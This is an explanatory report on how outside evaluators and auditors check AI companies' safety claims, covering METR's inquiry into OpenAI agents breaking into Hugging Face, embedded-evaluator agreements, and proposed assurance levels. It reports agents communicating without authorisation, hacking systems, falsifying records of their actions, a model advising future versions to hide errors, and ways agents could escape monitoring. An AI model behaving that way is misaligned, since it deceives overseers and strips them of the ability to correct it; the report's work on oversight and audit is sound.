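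METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The reason it gave was that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. That reason is troubling, even though leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is normal editing. Concern for those relationships also led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

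All of these pressures would tend to make the public report more favorable to the companies. METR published the alarming part of the conclusion despite them, which makes that part more credible. The reassuring part, that the agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust, deserves a little more caution.

### Checking after something has gone wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and describes their methods in unusual detail.

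OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on site at the end of July. In their first report to the company, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, so it invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI brought them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller set, which made six days in total. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public would have had conclusions based on much poorer evidence.

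The extra time also let the investigators correct a basic misunderstanding. They had assumed that a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was usually the name of one influential agent.

Their main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. Three people could not read all of that in the time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI had given the team free credits for its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. If the agents doing the analysis ran on those models, the team was using one OpenAI system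 to analyse another's behaviour.

The records were not entirely reliable either. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, the agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsification the team saw was small in scale, but it means a company can hand over its logs in good faith and still give an investigator false information, because the system under investigation helped write them.

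OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of its own inquiry, and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR included others as marked paraphrases.

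OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see that report before it was published, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so METR's account does not show where the two reports differ. Agreement between the reports on a point is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI may have taken the point from the investigators.

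METR's main contribution was an outside reading of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated, and that about 700 took part in the attack. It also concluded that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. A company could easily misjudge the agents' motives, or describe them in the way that suited it best, so a second opinion from people who had seen the raw chains of thought was valuable.

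Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, called the result "not exactly a complete study" in an article about the evaluators that OpenAI agreed to admit in November. METR may agree, since it put the word "brief" in the title. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. That investigation would have to trace the bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work.

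That longer kind of investigation would also reveal more about earlier safety work, because after a failure an investigator knows what to look for in the older records. The investigator could check whether the same behaviour appeared in training or earlier tests and, if so, whether anyone noticed it, reported it, and had the power to act. The earlier training incidents were the natural place to look for this, but they were out of scope.

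### Records that would show months of work

A company that spent six months on safety would have produced a lot of routine paperwork. For GPT-4, an investigator could look for five kinds of records from August 2022 to March 2023.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs | Which tests ran, on which checkpoint and when | Automatic tests can run every night without anyone reading the results |
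| Issue trackers | When testers reported each problem, and who fixed it | Staff may have reported problems in conversation or chat instead |
| Staffing and time records | How many people worked on safety, and for how long | A job title may not show what someone actually did |
| Computing records | How much computing power each test or training run used | One run may serve both safety and the product |
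| Release decisions | What managers knew, and whether test results changed the date or the model | Someone may have written the minutes to justify a decision after the fact |

A company could fairly easily clean up any one of these records before a reviewer arrived. Making all five agree would be much harder, because different people and systems produce them. If a tester reported a dangerous answer, there should be a log of the test that produced it, a message to whoever could fix it, and perhaps a training run the following week.

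The investigator should also choose which records to review, for example by picking ten working days at random from the seven months and asking for all the safety records from those days. A company that had worked steadily would have records from most of them, while one that had crammed its testing into the last three weeks would have none from many of them, even if it could assemble an impressive selection of its best work.

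Complete records could give a range for the amount of safety work, though they wouldn't separate it neatly from product work. The hours of people who worked only on safety would set a minimum, and the hours of everyone involved in post-training would set a generous maximum. If OpenAI's minimum came to twenty people for six months, few would dispute its claim, but a minimum of two people would make the claim less convincing.

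The published reviews have covered only parts of this evidence. The gpt-oss reviewers and the team that investigated the Hugging Face incident each read test transcripts. Anthropic showed METR the evidence behind one decision about a threshold. It also shared estimates of the computing power used in training, which were meant to show how capable its models might be and did not measure how much work had gone into safety. METR's published lists of the evidence it received in these reviews contain no staffing or time records.

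There is no sign that a company refused to provide records of staffing or hours. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic doesn't list them among its requests. METR had a good reason to ask for other things, because it was trying to find out whether the models were dangerous, and hours worked are weak evidence of that. With only a few weeks, an evaluator will usually learn more from the model's chain of thought than from timesheets.

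An evaluator could ask a company that advertises how long it worked on safety to support the number, and the assurance checklist offers a way to do this with little effort. The company would state how many staff-days it spent on safety before the release, and the evaluator would compare that figure with the records from a few days the evaluator chose.

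## Evaluators working inside the company

Reviewers who arrive after a release have to work from records, and few outsiders have arrived much earlier. Until recently, companies brought in outside evaluators only after post-training, close to the public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

### What tests of the final version miss

Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described testing to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes. An outsider who gets the model shortly before launch sees only the end of that cycle. Suppose the company noticed in March that the model lied about its work, and trained it to stop. An outsider who finds no lies in May can't tell whether the training made the model honest or taught it to hide its lies better.

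Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others), has made this argument most fully. It argues that tests of the final checkpoint will be insufficient to assess this risk, and proposes that outsiders carry out "training-run assessments" instead. The evaluator would study the whole of post-training, including intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, and the rewards it received, as well as how the developer responded to warning signs. The developer's response is the item closest to a claim like OpenAI's six months, because it concerns what staff did once they knew about a problem.

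In July 2026, Apollo reported that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also published a finding that, during training, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The two findings are compatible, since the model may have stopped doing this before release, or the habit may matter little for catastrophic risk. An outsider would need the training records to judge which explanation is right.

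Training records can also show whether a company trained its model to do well on a particular test, which would make a good score less informative. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, has said that outsiders need these records to check this for a test of whether models resist being shut down, TecnoAndroid reported.

The second gap is internal deployment, because a model may behave differently inside the company than in the public product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. An outsider who tested only the product would have got a reassuring result that didn't apply to the agents OpenAI's staff were running. In a post about models that work for long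 periods, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

The third gap is company procedure. Evaluators cannot learn from testing a model whether managers ignored a warning or staff were afraid to give one.

### From a pledge to signed agreements

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also embed them, and he promised them "employee-like access", NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

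Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They could observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. This would let them verify that the company "is keeping its safety commitments", which outsiders can't do with only a finished model.

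The work Anthropic listed for Accenture is narrower than that. It consists of testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture could do all of it well without checking whether Anthropic follows its own procedures.

Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said the money was for building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture said it was for "AI safety", which could include a lot of work that either company would have done anyway. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the companies follow through, because they stated only an expectation and described its purpose differently.

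AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, and more than 100 researchers warned against ties of this kind in an open letter. Anthropic said it was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company as promising to name further evaluators "in the coming weeks".

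Anthropic does not appear to have published detailed terms for Accenture. In September, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The best evidence of what Anthropic wanted is Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

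Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. Accenture's rights therefore depend on which group it belongs to, and Anthropic hasn't clearly said. If Anthropic treats Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Accenture needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay.

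The companies' main worry was that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the embedded teams work. Another was to bar embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both would reduce leaks, but the first would also make it harder for staff to speak frankly.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described them partly as a way to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House accord that AI companies had signed in September.

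### The four agreements

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, gives its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog thezvi, quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo wrote about the other groups.

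| Term | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
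| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data and results, flagged behaviour | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with staff | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
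| Who approves the evaluator's personnel | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public material | Unclear |
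| What the evaluator may publish | Two reports; facts from staff conversations only with an attestation or independent proof | Unclear | One report, covering released models only | Findings as the work progresses |
| Appeals | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | Unclear |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers will know what Transluce couldn't examine, even if they can't see the material themselves. The six weeks also include Christmas and New Year, which probably leaves about five weeks of normal work.

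The restriction on publication is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even though examining internal deployment was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside the company. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives the staff who use it, it can tell the committee but not the public. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but they haven't settled the details.

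METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run it examines. OpenAI described the plan tentatively, writing that it "intend[s]" to conduct two assessments with METR and that the second had only preliminary agreement. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the first would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models.

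Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings is its own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as verification of OpenAI's claims.

None of the four is examining how long or how hard OpenAI tests its models before release. Transluce comes closest, since it will review the scope and quality of the company's own tests. Evaluators also can't witness testing that happened before they arrived, so even much better access would mainly help verify future claims.

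### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has said in advance what it will try to establish, which makes its work easier to judge than the other three. The subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to get around the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. A company's assurance that its models don't do this is too vague to check. Apollo therefore divides it into four claims, each of which points to particular evidence:

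1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would be detectable.

The approach fits OpenAI's advice that evaluators state what claim a test was designed to examine and share the evidence that the result is valid. OpenAI wrote that such claims usually concern a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards or a comparison between models. Apollo's first and third claims instead concern what happened inside the company, so nobody could settle them by testing the released model.

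**Training incentives.** Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that score well. The first claim would be false if attempts that evaded a check tended to score higher than honest ones. Apollo will see results from training runs, including rewards and any available reasoning, so it can look for this directly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, an evaluator would want to know whether the attempts that left notes for future versions scored higher than the rest.

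The strength of a clean finding would depend heavily on how much Apollo had read. If its staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen attempts and found no rewarded subversion, it could still occur in up to 0.1% of attempts under the 3/n rule, or 10,000 attempts in a run of ten million. Some incentives would also be hard to see in any single attempt. For example, rewarding reports that contain no mistakes gives the model a reason to hide its mistakes as well as to correct them.

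**Tests and red teaming.** One confirmed example would refute the second claim, and models have produced such examples before. OpenAI and Apollo reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' models (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI, 2025). If Apollo finds nothing this time, readers will need to ask whether the tests were "strong" and whether the model recognised them as tests. Working inside the company helps Apollo check this, because it can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work.

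**Internal use.** One recorded, genuine attempt at subversion would refute the third claim. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. Much of that sounds like subversion, although the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, not in everyday use. So the claim can be true, if at all, only of particular models over particular dates. UA.News reports that OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to specific models and evaluation periods. Those dates will be the first thing to look for in Apollo's report, because finding no attempts in October would not show that there were none in July.

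The finding would also depend on OpenAI's monitoring, because Apollo will receive the behaviour that its monitors flagged. The most worrying attempts are those the monitors missed, and Apollo would have to search unflagged records to find them. The Hugging Face investigators had already found that agents sometimes falsify such records.

**Detectable reasoning.** The fourth claim is about what would happen if a model attempted subversion, so the evaluator may have to provoke an attempt. One way would be to train or instruct a model to evade its safeguards, then check whether a monitor reading its chain of thought catches it. A model that evaded its safeguards while its reasoning looked innocent would refute the claim. If the monitor caught every attempt, the result would apply only to the kinds of subversion that Apollo knew how to provoke. A model that has just been told to misbehave may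 write down its plans more openly than one that learned to misbehave over months of training. Further training could also make the result out of date.

This last claim is important because evaluators often rely on a model's reasoning to tell deliberate subversion from a mistake, both in tests and in records of internal use. If that reasoning were unreliable, clean findings on the second and third claims would be much less reassuring.

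Apollo has protected its right to report problems with its own evidence. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can check whether OpenAI keeps that promise when it requests redactions, since Apollo will have seen the text, but not when OpenAI withholds records that Apollo never receives.

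The rule on conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics said these terms were much weaker than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups really seemed able to talk to employees. She added that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other.

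Lack of access to Slack may be the most damaging restriction for anyone trying to verify past work, because staff messages show what people thought before they knew an outsider would ask. An engineer who wrote in May that nobody had time to read the test results might give an evaluator a more careful answer in December, without meaning to mislead anyone.

Apollo must also inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches the team without being approved by OpenAI. OpenAI would therefore learn of the contact before an unapproved employee could discuss a complaint about the company in any depth. Anthropic was less restrictive when METR reviewed the company's 2025 risk report, and let METR approach volunteers and other staff privately.

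OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that evaluators could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list, and that it had a process for confirming what they learned informally.

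OpenAI reasonably defends the pilots as a first step. The evaluators will see training data, checkpoints and monitoring records that outsiders have seldom seen, and Mowshowitz thought people should be glad of that because OpenAI did it voluntarily. But he also concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment, and noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord but not the promise of 12 September. He seems right on both counts. "Employee-like access" was among the easiest to check of OpenAI's 2026 statements about evaluators, and one of the evaluators has now said in writing that it doesn't have such access. OpenAI could still keep the promise in 2027.

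### The October dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 8 October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, said publicly that the company had punished them for raising safety concerns or working with outsiders.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking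 too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different account the next day in a statement, which Financial Express published in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what they had described in an open letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter that it is important to keep models' reasoning monitorable.

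Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers can report only what the company told them and what they suspect. The two accounts might describe the same conversations, if the researchers told METR things that OpenAI considered confidential and thought that doing so was part of their jobs.

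Whichever account is true, the firings may make other employees say less to evaluators. Employees have an obvious reason to hold back if OpenAI fired the three for being too open with evaluators, but they may also do so if it fired them for breaking a rule about sensitive information, because they don't know exactly where the three went wrong. The researchers wrote that the firings were already making former colleagues afraid. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the individual cases by publishing a list of what its staff may tell an embedded evaluator.

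Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship. It named METR as one of four evaluators in November, but on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

### The first findings from inside

The November agreements had produced no published assessment by early December, when Transluce was due to start. The first findings from embedded work at OpenAI come from a smaller trial that began before either chief executive made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could use internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued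 devices stayed in the building.

In those three weeks, the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including ways for agents to escape monitoring. An outsider testing a released model would probably have found none of them, because the monitoring system is not part of the product. The result is also relevant to Apollo's third claim, because if agents could have avoided the monitors before 21 July, an absence of alerts from that period is weak evidence that they behaved well.

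The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive material. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell whether the summary is missing a few technical details or a major finding. Apollo and Transluce have since obtained better terms that let them say publicly how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions.

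OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring again and would be a good opportunity to verify them.

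## When an auditor's finding can be trusted

The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring found real weaknesses, but an accountant would hesitate to call it an audit because the evaluators could not tell readers what OpenAI had removed from the published summary. An auditor normally has to say what an opinion leaves out.

### What an audit adds to a test

A specialist hired by a company to test something reports what happened. An auditor goes further and gives people who can't check for themselves an opinion on whether a claim is true or a company meets a standard.

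Someone has to write that standard down before anyone looks at the evidence. For the six-month claim, the standard would have to define when the period starts and what counts as safety work. The auditor also needs enough evidence, including some that the company did not pick, and enough independence to report an unwelcome finding.

Accountants already have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for auditing claims that aren't about past financial results. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by a firm that audits AI systems, explains that the standard separates five roles: the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the audit, the party that carries it out, and the people who will rely on the result. For the six-month claim, OpenAI did the work and counted the months, so it would hold three of the five roles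 if it also commissioned the audit. ISAE 3000 permits that, but it also lets a regulator or another outsider commission the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes that an auditor's report state which risks the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, how much confidence the work supports, and any reservations. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as auditors in other fields do. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

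Brundage and his co-authors also want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, because a company can alter a filter or add a tool the day after the auditor leaves. A claim about past work, such as "we spent six months", doesn't go out of date when the system changes, so in that respect it is easier to audit than a claim that the model is safe.

### The four assurance levels

Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap". The public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise less than that. Brundage, whom Fortune (2026) describes as OpenAI's former policy chief, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers would know how thoroughly an auditor had looked.

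| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with chains of thought; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
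| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety cases, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Negligence; policies that staff don't follow; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
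| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus surprise inspections, hardware checks and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

An AAL measures confidence in the auditor's finding, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Companies will be tempted to advertise their AAL as a safety grade, and many readers would probably take it that way.

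At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and more evidence. An auditor can be right about a company's flagship product and still miss a riskier model that only its staff use. At AAL-2, the auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one customers get. In the dispute over o3, OpenAI's critics had only the company's word on this.

Brundage and his co-authors count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. The review also shows AAL-1's weakness, since Anthropic corrected one of its written answers only after METR asked for details. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They suggested early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments began soon.

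Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, and its access to code and training data goes beyond what AAL-1 requires. But the audit covers only one kind of risk, and OpenAI selects most of the staff Apollo can speak to, so the audit probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

The scale is still a proposal. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and an AI insurance company. They know the work better than almost anyone, but their organisations would gain if AI companies had to buy or accept more audits.

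### Which level could test the six months

The five parts of OpenAI's claim would need different levels of audit.

| Part | Lowest level that could test it | What the auditor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | AAL-2 | Compare dated logs and computing records with the claim |
| Effort | AAL-2 for computing, AAL-3 for staff time | Add up computing use; inspect any staffing record |
| Content | AAL-2 | Sample the test logs, rerun some tests and interview the people who did them |
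| Results | AAL-1 | Run the same tests on the early version and the launch version |
| Sufficiency | None, without a standard | Compare the evidence with a threshold that someone set in advance |

An AAL-1 auditor could say something useful about the test results within weeks, if OpenAI still had the early version and supplied it. The auditor's finding on how long testing lasted would mostly repeat OpenAI's written statement.

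For most of the claim, AAL-2 is probably enough. Its main assumptions are that the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI forged records about GPT-4. The more likely problem is generous counting, such as classifying ordinary product work as safety work, and an auditor with logs and interviews could detect that. Brundage and his co-authors guess, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. That is at least five times what the outside experts' work on GPT-4 probably cost.

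The two highest levels depend on an auditor being present while the work happens. AAL-3 requires a continuous record, which no auditor could now produce for 2022, no matter what OpenAI agreed to show.

Even an AAL-4 auditor could not judge sufficiency, because the levels don't include a safety standard.

### Selection, payment, editing and dismissal

An auditor's finding can be trusted only if the auditor is willing to publish bad news. Enron's and Wirecard's auditors missed or tolerated enormous frauds, and the paper treats both cases as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

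A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. It may not even need to ask for a favourable opinion, because auditors can guess which opinions bring repeat business. Brundage and his co-authors would limit this with standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit. That rule is awkward in AI because many experts hold shares from earlier jobs and can't easily sell them while the company is private. Brundage and his co-authors would let experts who disclose such shares do narrow technical work under someone else's lead.

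Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor with equal fees from every client needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. An auditor that worked only for the leading AI companies would struggle to find that many clients, so it would have to take other work or accept a looser limit.

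The company's influence over the text is easier to restrict. The paper proposes that companies get set opportunities to correct factual errors, and that the auditor record the company's objections and how it dealt with them, so that readers can see where a finding was disputed. An arbitrator would settle disagreements about redaction.

An AI company can drop an evaluator by not inviting it back, which gives the company some power even over groups that refuse its money. METR, for instance, cited good relationships with companies as a reason for leaving unflattering material out of its 2026 report. Personal ties can matter too. AFP reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics doubted METR's independence because of its ties to people who work for or invest in Anthropic. METR says it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but a group can have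 close ties to a company that doesn't pay it.

### The Forum's letter and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. The Forum is an association of evaluation groups whose founders include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI.

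| What the letter asks for | What is publicly known about Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with AI companies, and no pay that depends on findings | Accenture does other business with Anthropic; its editorial control is unclear; there is no sign that its pay depends on findings |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree | The agreement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic has promised to add others |
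| Openness about methods, access, terms and findings, with redaction only on narrow grounds; direct contact with the board | Anthropic doesn't appear to have published detailed terms |
| Protection from retaliation, and funding that survives unflattering findings | Anthropic pays Accenture directly; no guarantee is known |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees who do similar work, including private talks with staff | Access "comparable to an employee's", without saying which employee's |

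Accenture probably fails the first condition, depending on how much business counts as "significant". Anthropic presented Accenture's work helping businesses and governments use AI as an advantage, because it shows Accenture how they rely on AI. But a firm that sells this help also has a reason to want customers to trust AI. Accenture could lose consulting work if it published a damaging report on Claude, even if Anthropic never complained.

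Anthropic's reasons for paying directly are fairly good. It called the work important and urgent, and no pooled or government fund was ready to pay for it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators until such a fund exists. Accenture will also work for other developers. Because of its size, Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small specialist could, though Faculty, the business doing the work, may depend on them much more.

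If METR later uses its own money to examine the same systems as Accenture, outsiders would learn more from comparing the two sets of findings than from either report alone, provided both groups can publish freely. Accenture's testing may be good, but Anthropic hasn't yet published enough about the terms of the work for readers to treat it as an audit.

The letter gives the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt more widely. Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay can't depend on the results. They also choose their own methods. Brundage and his co-authors suggest that watchdogs check whether published assessments meet AEF-1 on the evaluator's identity, scope, access limits and restrictions on publication. The letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters,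 but all three helped to found the Forum, so their adoption is weak evidence of how widely others will accept the standard.

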